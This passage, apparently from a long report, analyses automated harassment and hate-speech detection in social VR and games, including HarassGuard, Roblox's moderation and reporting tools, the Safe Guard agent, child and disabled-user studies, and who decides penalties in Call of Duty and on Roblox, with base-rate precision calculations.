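Harassment makes up 76% of the clips, so a program that always answered "harassment" would be 76% accurate. The LSTM/CNN model learned to give that answer almost every time. Its macro recall, the average of the percentages of each class it identified correctly, was 50.13%, compared with 50% for a program that always gives the same answer.

The same two measures reveal how often HarassGuard flags harmless behaviour. Let R be the share of harassing clips it flags and S the share of harmless clips it correctly leaves alone. If the test clips had the same mix as the whole dataset, its accuracy and macro recall give two equations:

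0.7606R + 0.2394S = 0.8809

(R + S) / 2 = 0.8260

The solution is R = 93.1% and S = 72.1%. HarassGuard therefore catches most harassment but wrongly flags about 28% of harmless clips.

The published scores support the assumption about the mix. All four match to four decimal places if HarassGuard judged all 3,408 clips and classified 2,414 of the harassing ones and 588 of the harmless ones correctly. In that case, the test would have included the 200 clips used for fine-tuning, but these are too few to raise the accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

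Most real encounters are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 clips contained harassment, HarassGuard would flag 93 of the 100 harassing clips and about 2,770 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 3%. Two friends who chat for an hour fill 360 clips, and the system would flag about 100 of them.

Accuracy is also misleading about which version is best. The table shows the same calculation for other versions in the study. The transformer's figures are less exact because its scores imply a slightly different mix of test clips.

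| Version | Accuracy | Harassment flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Precision if 1% of clips are harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 66.8% | 59% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, definitions and questions | 81.5% | 79% | 11% | 7% |
| HarassGuard, definitions and questions | 88.1% | 93% | 28% | 3% |
| Video transformer | 88.0% | 92% | About 26% | 3–4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost seven points but more than doubled the share of harmless clips that the system flagged. About three-quarters of the fine-tuning clips showed harassment, which probably biased the model toward flagging clips.

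Accuracy was lowest, at 32%, when Lee and colleagues added a few labelled examples to the prompt without fine-tuning the model. But the scores imply that this version flagged only one of the 816 harmless clips, while catching 11% of the harassment. If 1% of clips showed harassment, almost half of its flags would be correct. One false alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but a platform that wanted to act automatically might reasonably start from this version rather than the most accurate one.

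HardenVR looks better on the same test. If its recall of 98.28% applied equally to harassing and harmless acts, it would wrongly flag 1.7% of harmless acts. If 1% of acts were harassment, its precision would then be about 37%. However, the two systems had different tasks and data, so this does not show that motion data is better than video.

Both sets of figures probably overstate how well the systems work. The participants acted out the harassment as instructed, and neither team describes a test on people whose movements were absent from the training data. Lee and colleagues cut each recording into several clips, so a model could train on one ten-second clip of an encounter and be tested on the next. A model could also use the room as a clue. All 168 clips from the climbing room were harmless, so a model could get a fifth of the harmless clips right by recognising the wall. All the blocking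 clips came from the communication room.

The single avatar is another limitation. VRChat users appear as animals, robots and household objects, and a model that has learned to recognise a punch from one human-shaped avatar may fail with these. Lee and colleagues plan to test other avatars and to reduce each one to a skeleton before classifying its movements. *Avatar Appearance and Behavior of Potential Harassers Affect Users' Perceptions* (2024) found that users broadly agreed about which behaviour was harassment but perceived it differently depending on the harasser's avatar, so a label that is right for one avatar may be wrong for another that makes the same movement.

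### The hammer game

In Whack-a-Pig, one of HarassGuard's rooms, players swing hammers at pigs that pop up at random. A player may make exactly the same arm movement to hit a pig as to attack another player, so a classifier needs data on what the hammer was aimed at.

HardenVR's 42 numbers do not include the positions of objects. If two players stand side by side at the game, the system could record a fast swing that ends near someone's body but not the pig between them. A video frame can show the pig, but it may lack the reaction that would confirm a blow in a film of real people, because an avatar's body doesn't recoil when someone hits it.

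Even with a perfect view of the target, a detector could not always tell harassment from play. Two friends may hit each other with the hammers for fun, but a stranger may do the same to someone who wants to play in peace. Lee and colleagues argue that a detector should take into account the theme of the room, whether the users are friends and how long the behaviour lasts. The instructions printed in their paper define types of harassment but do not include the rules of the game or the users' relationship. Their harmless clips show ordinary play and conversation, so the test does not show whether HarassGuard can recognise a friendly fight.

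Following someone is just as hard to judge from a short clip. In the study, this means tracking a user repeatedly over time, but ten seconds of it look much like one friend walking behind another. Neither system analyses speech, so neither can apply the rule, used by many of Blackwell and colleagues' interviewees, that behaviour becomes harassment when it continues after a request to stop. A system that combined movement with speech could check whether the target had said "stop" and whether the other person then backed off.

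Context matters less once an attack is clear. Participants rated harassment almost equally unpleasant on average in the hammer game (4.14) and the communication room (4.12), although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The type of act made a larger difference. Aggressive behaviour scored 2.88 for how real it felt, compared with 3.93 for blocking and 4.24 for a face pushed up close. One participant described the aggressive acts as unpleasant but closer to annoying. A personal boundary already deals with faces pushed up close, but it does not stop blocking, which felt almost as real. A detector could therefore add most by catching blocking, but blocking has the fewest clips in the dataset.

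### Seven to sixteen seconds

Both systems have to collect some movement before they can classify it, just as Roblox's voice classifier has to wait for the speaker to finish. HarassGuard needs ten seconds of video and then takes an average of 5.52 seconds to classify it. The table shows the total delay for acts at the beginning and end of a clip.

| System | Clip or window | Inference | Result after an act at the start | Result after an act at the end |
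|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardenVR | 3 s | About 4 s | About 7 s | About 4 s |
| LSTM/CNN | 10 s | 1.40 s | 11.40 s | 1.40 s |
| Video transformer | 10 s | 3.16 s | 13.16 s | 3.16 s |
| HarassGuard | 10 s | 5.52 s | 15.52 s | 5.52 s |

The inference times come from different machines. HardenVR ran on a powerful data-centre chip, the two baselines on a consumer graphics card, and GPT-4o on a remote service. None of the totals includes the time to choose and deliver a penalty.

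HardenVR also takes longer to analyse a window than the window lasts. A single copy processing windows in sequence would fall another second behind with each one and be about 20 seconds late after a minute. The platform would need to run several copies in parallel for each group of users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped for a faster system.

HarassGuard could respond sooner if it started a new clip every two seconds instead of every ten. The result would then arrive between 5.5 and 7.5 seconds after the act. But the system would have to classify five times as many clips and would have five times as many chances to raise a false alarm.

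These delays are too long to prevent a slap but short enough to interrupt someone who keeps groping or following a target, as the stranger in QuiVr did. A distance check runs almost instantly and needs very little computing, so a platform could use one to decide when to run the slower classifier. This would save computing and filter out many harmless clips. If harassment made up 10% of the remaining clips, HarassGuard's precision would rise from 3% to about 27%, provided its error rates stayed the same. Those rates might get worse, because the remaining harmless clips would show hugs, handshakes and other close contact. The system would also miss objects thrown from a distance.

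### Motion data identifies people

People move their heads and hands in characteristic ways, so a recording of these movements can identify them. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nair, Guo and colleagues, which reported uniquely identifying more than 50,000 VR users from head and hand motion. Anyone who holds earlier recordings of a user could therefore recognise them even if they open a new account under a false name, perhaps to escape a stalker.

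Wang and colleagues removed names, ages and genders from their dataset and restrict access to verified researchers. The restriction is important because people's movements can still identify them. The dataset contains recordings of 22 people, and a platform that kept such data for every user would hold far more.

A social VR platform already has to send users' head and hand positions to other people's headsets to make avatars move. A detector that analysed these positions as they arrived and immediately deleted them would add little privacy risk. Storing them is riskier, but the platform needs to do so if it wants to train a model or let penalised users appeal.

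Lee and colleagues present video as more private because it does not contain raw positions or button presses. Six still frames do reveal much less about how someone moves than a continuous motion recording. But the system relies on the platform attaching cameras to all users or a bystander filming the encounter. In the study, four virtual cameras followed the participants and a fifth recorded what each participant saw. On a public platform, cameras like these would capture who met whom, what they did together and who was nearby.

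Video can also yield motion data. Lee and colleagues have experimented with software that extracts an avatar's skeleton from images, and plan to use it to handle different avatars. A skeleton extracted from a few frames is less precise than the headset's own measurements, but continuous video from several angles would reduce this privacy advantage. Privacy also depends on who receives the images. The researchers placed their frames at public web addresses so that GPT-4o could retrieve them. They had anonymised the frames, and their participants had agreed to take part, but not everyone in a public virtual room would have agreed.

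Video makes a fair process easier because a moderator or a penalised user can watch a clip and dispute what it shows, whereas few people could make sense of a table of coordinates. HarassGuard's short written reason may also help, although it does not prove why the model assigned the label. Of the 14 participants, seven thought platforms do not respond properly to harassment, six did not know, and several said they had never heard what happens after an incident.

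### Roblox's scans of whole scenes

Roblox runs the best-documented live system that may assess avatar movement. In March 2026 the company introduced real-time multimodal moderation, which analyses avatars, text and 3D objects together. A shirt, a drawing and a pose may each pass a separate check but break the rules in combination. If the system repeatedly finds violations on one server, which is a single running copy of a game, it shuts down that server and leaves the rest of the game open.

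It is less clear how much the system detects from movement. Roblox wrote that it captures all the elements "in a specific moment", which describes a snapshot. But Matt Kaufman, the company's chief safety officer, said in an interview for Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026) that the system takes periodic snapshots of what players see and also checks patterns of avatar movement for departures from normal play. Fox News likewise quotes Roblox as saying it can evaluate "avatar movements in real-time".

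These accounts can be reconciled if Roblox uses unusual movement as one warning sign among several. Unusual movement alone does not identify a particular act such as groping, since a player who exploits a glitch or invents a new dance may also move unusually. Roblox's first models for shutting down servers cover sexual and discriminatory scenes, according to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026). Punching, following and blocking, the acts in HarassGuard's data, would not obviously fit either category.

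Roblox first ran the system in "shadow mode", in which it flagged servers without closing them and people checked the flags. Human reviewers still assess its false positives every day. The company has published no error rates, but it reports about 5,000 shutdowns a day, or 0.006% of daily servers, which implies a total of about 83 million servers a day. The low share shows that shutdowns are rare, but it doesn't measure how many of them were justified or how many violations the system missed.

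A shutdown also interrupts the game for everyone on the server because of one person's behaviour. The game blurs, and everyone, including the offender, can then join another server. Game creators objected on Roblox's developer forum that a player could build something obscene, get the server closed, join the next one and start again. Roblox says it watches for unusual numbers of shutdowns and has people review them. It acts against individual users when it can attribute a violation to them, as with an offensive avatar or chat message, and is working on ways to do so more often.

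Identifying the offender is easier when the violation is an avatar's appearance, because the system needs to examine only one avatar at one moment, whereas a grope involves two avatars and a change in their positions over time. Roblox (2026) can reset a rule-breaking avatar by removing all its clothing items, and tells the user which policy the avatar violated.

### Ray casting after a report

Roblox's "3D spatial moderation", which the press covered in August 2026, collects evidence when a player opens a report. It does not detect harassment from movement. Roblox (2026) explains the method in *How In-Game Reporting Works on Roblox*, an engineering article from July.

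Reports used to rely mainly on chat logs. When engineers tried adding screenshots, they could not always tell which user an avatar belonged to if several avatars overlapped. They solved this with ray casting, which traces straight lines from the viewer into the 3D scene to find out what each line hits. The process has four steps:

1. The player opens a report, and the software lists everyone in the session.
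2. It drops the players who are outside the reporter's view.
3. It casts rays to find the part of the screen that each remaining avatar occupies.
4. It saves a screenshot together with these outlines, so that each figure in the picture has a user's name attached.

The software finds the outlines in 3.5 milliseconds on average, and the reporter can then mark the offending avatar in the picture. For other objects, such as a flower in a crowded garden, the software copies the important parts of the scene and lets the reporter select the object in the copy. About 19% of eligible reports include such marks.

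The evidence comes from the reporter's own device, because players' screens can differ from what the server records. This lets moderators see what the reporter saw, but it also lets someone with a modified copy of the game fake evidence. Roblox says it compares various signals to filter out false evidence.

Roblox automatically removes more than 19,000 avatars a month in response to player reports, according to its figures for March 2026. Rezende (2026), in *Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA 'Observadora' e Moderação Espacial em 3D*, gives the same number per day, which is probably a mistake. Rezende also writes that a report saves the last 20 seconds of the scene in 3D, so that moderators can replay it from any angle. In July, Roblox described only snapshots and said that it planned to capture sequences later in the year. It may have launched the feature in the weeks before Rezende's article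 appeared, but Roblox's own account is better evidence of what the system did that summer.

A snapshot can show a hand on another avatar's chest but not whether the hand stayed there or followed when the target moved away. Roblox says that some violations, such as emotes (preset animations like dances) combined with movement, do not show up in a single moment, and that it is developing a way to detect them. A 20-second replay would give a reviewer most of what was missing in the QuiVr case, if the target managed to open a report in time.

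Reporters also learn more about the outcome than they used to. Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) says that the company can notify the reporter in about 99% of cases where a report leads to action. The new process sends each report to the relevant team with the evidence attached, and immediately shows the reporter how to block the other player. That advice will usually help somebody who is still being followed sooner than the review will.

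Utrecht University's *Moderating Social XR* project is working on combining automatic detection with human review. Its researchers are training models to recognise harassment in gestures and invasions of personal space, and moderators would check the flags before removing anyone. If 1% of clips contained harassment and the models had HarassGuard's current error rates, moderators would have to dismiss about 30 harmless clips for each real case.

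## AI moderators inside the virtual room

Players notice Roblox's and Activision's moderation systems only when they are warned or muted. Researchers have also tried giving the moderator an avatar, so that people in a virtual room can see it respond to abuse. In *Safe Guard*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2024) built such an agent for VRChat. It uses GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, both to talk with users and to detect hate speech in what they say.

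### From speech to warning

Safe Guard joins VRChat through an ordinary user account. With one user, it holds a conversation and checks what the user says. In a group, it checks the conversation without joining in. Each check has five steps:

1. The software starts recording when the sound passes a set volume and stops after up to two seconds of silence.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording.
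3. GPT-3.5 receives the transcript with a definition of hate speech and four labelled examples, and answers yes or no.
4. Meanwhile, a small neural network scores the sound of the recording, using its loudness and 40 numbers that describe its frequencies. A score above 0.5 counts as hate speech.
5. If both models detect hate speech, a warning appears in the agent's dialogue.

In a trial on 50 videos, GPT-3.5 without the definition in step 3 was right 58% of the time and recognised only 19% of the harmless videos as harmless. Adding the definition raised its accuracy to 83%, and adding the examples raised it by another two percentage points.

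The definition also limits what the agent can catch. It covers only attacks on people for attributes such as race, religion, disability or sex, so it excludes other threats and insults. The detection prompts that Xu and colleagues published contain only the current transcript, not the agent's stored memory of earlier conversations, which includes each user's apparent mood. The agent could therefore miss a threat that emerges over several turns, like the one Taylor Morgan received in Valorant.

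Safe Guard only gives warnings and does not mute, remove or report anyone. Xu and colleagues see it as a first step towards helping human moderators.

### Half the hate speech for fewer false alarms

To test the agent, the researchers collected 204 YouTube clips of up to 20 seconds and labelled 104 of them as hate speech. They logged in to VRChat with a second account and played the clips through its microphone. The last column below applies the measured error rates to speech in which 1% of clips contain hate speech.

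| Version | Hate speech flagged | Harmless clips flagged | Accuracy | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 95% | 6% | 95% | 14% |
| Sound alone | 53% | 21% | 67% | 2.5% |
| Both must agree | 53% | 1% | 75% | 35% |

Requiring both models to agree removed five of GPT-3.5's six false alarms, but also about 44 of its 99 correct flags. This tradeoff looks poor in the test, where half the clips were hateful, but it would be better in ordinary conversation, where violations are rarer. If 1% of 10,000 clips were violations, the combined version would miss 42 more of them than GPT-3.5 alone and raise about 495 fewer false alarms. Roblox's classifier catches 68% of English violations at the same 1% false positive rate as the combined version, although it looks for a wider range of offences and was tested on different clips.

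The sound model is the weak part, missing almost half of the hate speech. Its training videos, from the video-sharing site BitChute, contain mostly long monologues, whereas people in VRChat talk in short turns. Xu and colleagues attribute the misses to a shortage of training data. They chose the 0.5 threshold because it is customary, so a different one might work better.

The 1% false positive rate reflects one wrongly flagged clip out of 100 harmless ones, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. That would cut the precision in the table from 35% to about 10%. Music, singing and laughter caused many of the errors, and all three are common in social VR. The test also did not include a group conversation. An agent that joins through an ordinary account presumably receives the room's mixed audio, so it may detect a slur without being able to tell who said it.

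Processing took about 1.5 seconds on average, including 0.95 seconds for transcription and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. This excludes the silence that ends a recording. If the software waits the full two seconds, the warning arrives about 3.5 seconds after the speaker stops, or 6.5 seconds after the start of a three-second insult. A newer model that accepts audio directly could skip transcription and might judge tone better than the small network does, but the software would still have to wait for silence.

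### Big Buddy and the tower game

Safe Guard's test measured detection but not how people react to a moderator they can see. *Big Buddy* (Fiani, Bretin and colleagues, 2023) studied these reactions in 43 children aged 8 to 16. Its moderator, Big Buddy, was a large robot-like avatar with a monotone voice. The researchers scripted its behaviour to simulate an automatic moderator, without any working AI.

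Each child put on a headset, entered a virtual classroom and raced to build a tower of five blocks. The four opponents were computer characters, though the researchers told the children they were real players from around the world. Each opponent knocked down the child's tower. Big Buddy, the moderator, was absent in one round, and in the others it announced a punishment aloud and in a speech bubble. After every round, the children rated how they had felt when the tower fell.

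| Big Buddy's response | Difference from the round without Big Buddy |
|---|---|
| Reset the saboteur's points to zero | Children felt safer (p = 0.03) |
| Reset the points and notified the saboteur's parents | No significant difference |
| Did both and excluded the saboteur from the game | Children felt less sad (p = 0.01) |

The children's anger stayed about the same in every round. According to the paper's abstract, exclusion made children feel both safer and less sad, but the detailed results show a significant gain in safety only for the mildest punishment. Harsher punishments may also have helped, since a sample of this size can miss moderate effects, but the study gives no reason to think that severity makes children feel safe.

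The study also cannot show whether the visible body matters. Big Buddy always appeared together with a punishment, so a points reset by an invisible system might have worked just as well. Some of the interviews support this possibility. Nine children said they had hardly noticed the avatar until it intervened, and eight were annoyed by its absence because nobody punished the saboteur. Big Buddy also never made a mistake, so the study did not test how children would feel about an agent with Safe Guard's error rates, which would sometimes punish an innocent child in front of the class.

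In the interviews, 25 children said that Big Buddy would make them feel safer in other kinds of bullying too. One felt the opposite, saying "all I felt was him staring at me". The children also disagreed about which punishments were fair. Thirteen considered the points reset fair, seven thought exclusion was the fairest punishment, and seven found the combined punishments too severe. However, the children's average ratings after each round were higher for the full set of punishments than for the reset alone. Two children wanted a warning before any ban.

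The researchers also interviewed 17 parents, who had watched a recording of the game. Nine found the moderator's presence reassuring, but several doubted that notifying a bully's parents would achieve anything. One wanted the moderator to intervene in the background, while another wanted it to name the offender in front of everyone. Seven did not fully trust the system. Eight asked for notifications as incidents happened. One parent thought these could spoil the children's fun, and another suggested a single notification or a report at the end of the day.

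Families did not agree on an appearance either. Eleven children liked Big Buddy as it was, and eleven wanted it to look more human. The researchers sorted the children's preferences into three groups, one favouring a strict, teacher-like figure, another a friendlier one, and the third no body at all. The team later also gathered experts' views for *Pikachu would electrocute people who are misbehaving* (2024).

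### Where adult users disagree

*Towards Leveraging AI-based Moderation to Address Emergent Harassment in Social Virtual Reality*, by Kelsea Schulenberg and colleagues, reports on 39 interviews held in March and April 2022. None of the major social VR platforms used AI moderation then, so the participants based their answers on Discord, Reddit and games. Most welcomed the idea because they expected software to apply the same rule every time, watch many rooms at once and never need a break. One compared it to cameras in a shop, which deter thieves who think they can get past the staff.

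Some participants also worried that an AI would enforce rules too consistently. One expected it to block two friends for the words they always use with each other, and another asked whether it would flag the nudes in a virtual art museum. A third said that a human moderator can recognise an unintended offence and give the person a second chance, while a machine would just punish them. Others doubted that software could handle accents, background noise and hints. In a horror world, where players are supposed to startle one another, it might mistake normal play for harassment.

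The participants differed more sharply on three questions:

- **Whether AI is fairer than people.** Most thought so, because software has no emotions and does not take sides. One woman imagined a human moderator treating a Black user as a harasser for behaviour that the moderator would accept from a white user. Others replied that an AI inherits the biases of its makers, and one had met the view among developers that nobody can be harassed in VR.
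- **Whether AI protects privacy.** Two Black women who used social VR for work trusted software more than a human moderator, who might repeat what they said in meetings. A volunteer moderator in VRChat predicted that users would abandon the platform if it announced that an AI was recording their voices, unless it also published the code.
- **Who should act first.** Some wanted users to raise the alarm, with AI and human moderators in support. Others wanted the AI to watch for risks and leave decisions to people. One proposed that the AI should ignore a user's first block, remove the user after 20, and bring in a person only for an appeal.

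These answers record what the interviewees expect. Their belief that AI is fairer conflicts with the evidence on dialect and targeted groups in text moderation, and the camera comparison depends on people knowing what the system can detect. The interviews are better evidence of what users would object to. Schulenberg and colleagues recruited a varied group, including 17 women and 18 Black participants, but they found them through online forums, and 32 lived in the United States.

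In a later project, *Comforting and Small Like a House Cat* (2025), researchers asked 20 women about AI as a companion to the target instead of a guard for the room. According to a summary in *Safety vs. Social Image* (Zhang, Killough and colleagues, 2026), the women imagined companions that were easy to reach, gave information, offered emotional support or protected them. They also warned that a companion could become another tool for surveillance or harassment, and wanted to stay in control of it.

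### Protection that singles people out

Zhang and colleagues studied what a moderation system should do after it detects harassment. Their participants were 11 people with disabilities, aged 18 to 64, five of whom had experienced disability-related harassment in social VR. Each participant had an avatar with a sign of their disability, such as a cane, a wheelchair or a sunflower symbol for invisible conditions. Another avatar mocked them verbally, made insulting gestures or grabbed at the cane, and changed into a caricature of a disabled person.

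The harasser did this from four distances, marked by coloured rings on the floor, and participants felt less safe as it came closer. Nine of the 11 participants set their limit at the zone between 1.5 and 4 feet, because by then they were sure the abuse was meant for them. The outer edge of that zone is close to the gap Meta chose for its original personal boundary. However, the rings ran from green on the outside to red at the centre, and the colours themselves may have suggested danger.

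Participants then discussed ways to protect themselves, including four that the researchers had prepared.

| Protection | What it does | Main objection or change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A label above the avatar explains its cane or symbol | It gives trolls something to mock; a small icon that opens on request would be less conspicuous |
| Educate | A sign explains which words are offensive | It should come from the platform and greet everyone, because people take a platform more seriously than one user |
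| Consent | A shield and a warning appear when someone reaches for the cane | It may stop people who are only walking past; it could wait for a third attempt |
| Defence | The harasser's avatar freezes, the target gets a prompt to block and report, and the harasser has 20 seconds to stop or face removal | It may punish a joke between friends, and it makes a scene |

The shield can stop a stranger from snatching a virtual cane, but it also shows everyone nearby that the user needs protection. Several participants had spent years resisting the idea that disabled people are fragile or oversensitive. Two preferred to joke with a harasser to look relaxed, and one of them did not want to seem preachy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that some participants put their social image ahead of their safety.

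Others wanted to avoid attention because they feared retaliation. One said the label would backfire because trolls are everywhere in VRChat. Another feared that a harasser asked to stop using offensive language would next target the person who had spoken up.

In *Beyond Harassment*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 67 disabled people who had experienced harassment in social VR and collected 152 incidents. They identified 19 types of harm, one of which was that people became reluctant to disclose their disability, even outside VR. A protection that makes disability more conspicuous could add to that harm.

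The participants in the co-design study also disagreed about how much patience harassers deserve. Six wanted to give harassers time to correct themselves, and some of these six thought most offenders were ignorant rather than hostile. One saw no reason to educate strangers and blocked them instead.

Their experiences also show how a detector could wrongly flag the people it is meant to protect. One participant, who uses a wheelchair in real life, entered a VRChat world with a wheelchair avatar, and other users took it for a troll's joke. A system trained to flag mocking avatars could make the same mistake. Participants suggested that the system look for repeated behaviour and consider a user's record before acting. Two proposed giving every user a safety score. This would spare well-behaved strangers a consent request, but any past false alarms would also count against users in new encounters.

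Zhang and colleagues recommend handling conflicts out of public view. They propose enclosing the two people in a temporary private bubble that nobody else can see or hear into. This would spare the target an audience, but it would also leave her alone with the harasser, away from bystanders, whose reactions two participants used to judge whether a room was safe. Their other proposal, a discreet exit to another area, avoids isolating the target with the harasser but makes the target leave. A third idea is to have the platform present every protection as its own action, so that the harasser has nobody to blame. This is easy to implement and fits what participants said about authority, but a harasser who has just insulted one person can probably still guess whom the system is protecting.

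### Comparing the responses

The table compares five responses from the target's point of view. Speed is measured from the moment the system or the target decides to act and excludes detection time. Standing is how other people in the room see the target afterwards.

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Effect on the target's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to the speaker | Almost immediate | Imposes no restriction, though the speaker may resent it | Little, because others see nothing |
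| Public rebuke | Almost immediate | Poor, because the room has already heard it | Can show support or mark the target as fragile |
| Muting for one listener | Immediate once chosen | Complete | None at first, but others still hear the abuse |
| Separating avatars | Almost immediate | Complete | Little if the rule covers everyone; more if a shield surrounds one person |
| Calling a human | Depends on who is available | Depends on the decision | Varies with how discreetly the moderator acts |

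Private warnings have the best evidence of changing behaviour. Roblox reported fewer violations after it introduced its notices, although its figures don't rule out other causes. For public rebukes, the Big Buddy study measured how targets felt but not whether real offenders stopped. Users in an earlier survey called blocking quick and effective, and German adults who watched videos of a virtual world rated it safer with a bubble. The column on standing is based only on preferences, mainly those of the 11 people in the co-design study. Nobody has measured how bystanders see a target after each response.

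Reversibility matters because detectors make mistakes. At a 1% base rate, only about one in seven flags from GPT-3.5 alone would be correct. A public rebuke would therefore usually shame an innocent person and draw attention to a supposed victim who had no complaint. A private question to the listener would do much less damage. One participant in the co-design study asked for a prompt that appears when someone is behaving badly and offers to block them. The listener could dismiss a wrong prompt with one gesture, and the more sensitive version of the detector would catch 95% of the hate speech instead of 53%. Frequent wrong prompts would still become tiresome, and might make people suspicious of strangers who had done nothing.

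Muting a speaker for one listener has the same drawback as a bubble that hides a harasser only from the target. Others still hear the insults, but the target can no longer answer them. Privately warning the speaker at the same time would at least address the source. If the speaker makes threats, a target who has muted them may miss a sign of real danger, so the platform should keep the evidence and alert a person.

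Human moderators can distinguish a joke between friends from an attack, and many of Schulenberg and colleagues' participants wanted them to handle the difficult cases. But they are often absent. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of social VR in which moderators dealt with only 24% of incidents. The Horizon Worlds tester said a trained guide was present during the groping and moved away. An agent that summons a moderator helps only if one is on duty, has the power to act and knows what to do. The agent could make the moderator more likely to help by sending the recording with the alert, so that the target does not have to describe the incident in front of the room.

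## Who decides on a warning, a mute or a ban

Suppose a Warzone player tells a stranger on the team, "I know where you live." Between friends this could be a joke, but from a stranger after a lost match it sounds like a threat. The examples Modulate used to train ToxMod largely determine whether the model scores such a sentence as threatening. Activision wrote the code of conduct, and according to Olaizola Rosenblat, each game's code sets the threshold at which ToxMod escalates a case.

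A code of conduct doesn't say how high a detector's score must be to count as harassment, so somebody has to decide. A studio that leaves this to its vendor gives up part of its power to make rules. Bradshaw and Jackson (2026), in *Trust, Play, and Platforms*, quote a former Meta employee's warning that a company that lets contractors make these decisions has "outsourced policy". A studio can keep more control by testing the detector on clips its own staff have labelled and adjusting the threshold, though it can't easily change what the model has already learned.

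### Conflicting accounts of Call of Duty

Before ToxMod, people decided on voice penalties. Activision (2022) announced that its moderation team could mute a player in all in-game voice chat after confirming other players' reports. Accounts of what happens now conflict:

- Activision's 2023 questions and answers, quoted in PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat*, stated that the system "only submits reports about toxic behavior" and that Activision determines how to enforce its rules. PC Gamer inferred that a human would, in theory, judge each case before any action.
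- The fan site article Two Average Gamers' *Call of Duty's Anti-Toxicity Data Is Public* goes further, claiming that a person makes every enforcement decision.
- In Olaizola Rosenblat's fictional scenario, the software restricts the speaker at once, while a moderator reviews the case.

Activision's statement means that Modulate does not decide the penalties, but it doesn't specify whether Activision's employees or its software do. An employee could listen to every clip, or a program could mute everyone whose flag was severe enough. The company's other statements are consistent with both possibilities. At launch, Activision said it would use ToxMod "to identify in real-time and enforce against toxic speech". In November 2025, Call of Duty described ToxMod as part of a "detection layer" that feeds Activision's own enforcement systems.

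These documents do not support the fan site's claim about every decision. The scenario is also weak evidence because Olaizola Rosenblat invented it for teaching, although she did interview Modulate's chief executive. It is therefore unclear whether a person approves each mute in Call of Duty.

Activision imposed 8.3 million penalties for voice, text and usernames combined in the year or so after Black Ops 6 came out. If a moderator spent one minute on each, the work would take about 138,000 hours, or roughly 75 people working full time for a year. A company of Activision's size could employ that many, so the number of penalties does not show whether people or software made the decisions. People do decide some cases, since Activision said in October 2024 that a new system passes critical reports about usernames to its moderation team.

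Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto, gives a clearer picture of automatic penalties. Its *Transparency Report* for 2025 names ToxMod as an example of the tools its services may use. These tools flag content for human moderators or, in certain cases, penalise accounts directly. Software alone made 528,506 of the company's proactive enforcement decisions, and people took part in the other 186,474. Together, these decisions led to 679,657 suspensions of access to a feature. If no decision led to more than one suspension, software alone imposed at least 493,000 of them. The figures do not separate voice from other content, and Activision may work differently.

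### Automatic penalties on Roblox

Roblox is more open about its use of automatic penalties. Besides the automatic warnings, real-time detection lets the company temporarily suspend users for voice chat violations, according to Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Roblox says it uses AI only where AI clearly outperforms human moderators on both precision and recall. It assigns rare cases, complex investigations and appeals to people.

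| Step | Call of Duty | Roblox |
|---|---|---|
| Training the detector | Modulate | Roblox |
| Writing the rules and setting the threshold | Activision, using Modulate's scores | Roblox |
| Flagging speech | Automatic | Automatic |
| Warning | Activision; human role unclear | Automatic |
| Temporary mute or suspension | Activision; human role unclear | Automatic in at least some cases |
| Permanent ban | Activision; human role unclear | Roblox; human role unclear |
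| Appeal | Permanent bans only, to Activision | Offered with the notice; people decide |

Roblox's European figures don't supply the numbers missing from this table. In 2025 the company took 2.56 million measures in the EU on its own initiative, 71% of them by automated means alone. But in every category, the number of measures that began with automatic detection exactly equals the number of content removals. Read literally, this means that software alone detected none of the violations behind 599,248 account suspensions and terminations, which is hard to reconcile with the real-time voice suspensions described in the same document. Roblox may have counted those suspensions differently or left them out, so the 71% is a poor guide to how much of its voice moderation is automated.

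Roblox game developers seem to have little say over voice penalties. In *Improve Voice Chat Moderation for Verified Adults in 17+ Games*, a developer complained that players in games for older users received temporary bans for words such as "damn", "drunk" and "vodka". The developer asked Roblox to loosen its moderation in those games, which would be unnecessary if developers could do it themselves.

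Central control stops a careless or hostile owner from switching off protection, but it also imposes one standard on very different games. On Reddit, as Bradshaw and Jackson describe it, the company sets minimum rules and volunteer moderators can add stricter ones for their own communities. Roblox could divide control over voice chat in a similar way, fixing the rules on threats and hate speech but letting owners decide whether to allow swearing in games for adults.

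### Less power for the machine as penalties grow

A classifier can be reliable enough to send a warning without being reliable enough to ban someone. Let q be the probability that a flag is correct, H the harm that a penalty prevents if the flag is correct, and W the harm it does if the flag is wrong. Acting automatically does more good than harm only if

qH > (1 − q)W, or q > W / (H + W).

If a mistaken penalty does as much harm (W) as a justified one prevents (H), the flag has to be more than 50% likely to be correct. If W is 19 times H, the threshold rises to 95%. Longer penalties that are harder to undo raise both W and H, but in the first hours they usually raise H by less, because a mute already stops the speaker from abusing anyone over voice chat.

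Only software could impose a ten-second mute in time, but in a ranked match even a mute that short could stop a player from warning teammates about an attack and lose the team the round. Suppose five teammates each speak ten harmless clips, and each clip has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that the system wrongly mutes at least one of them during the match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a 0.1% chance per clip, it would be about 5%. Even a very short mute therefore needs a strict threshold, and a warning would often be better.

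An appeal can't restore those ten seconds. For typed chat, Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?* says it may not be possible to reverse a short mute immediately. The player's record then matters more than the mute, because a false alarm left on it can lengthen the next penalty. Players should be able to have the mistake removed even after the mute has ended.

A voice suspension lasts long enough for a moderator to lift a mistaken one before it ends. Çakır, writing for Dot Esports, wrote that a first suspension in Modern Warfare III lasts about 48 hours and a fourth lasts a month or more. Software could impose the suspension at once and send the clip to a moderator. If the moderator lifted a mistaken 48-hour suspension after two hours, the player would lose only those two hours of voice chat.

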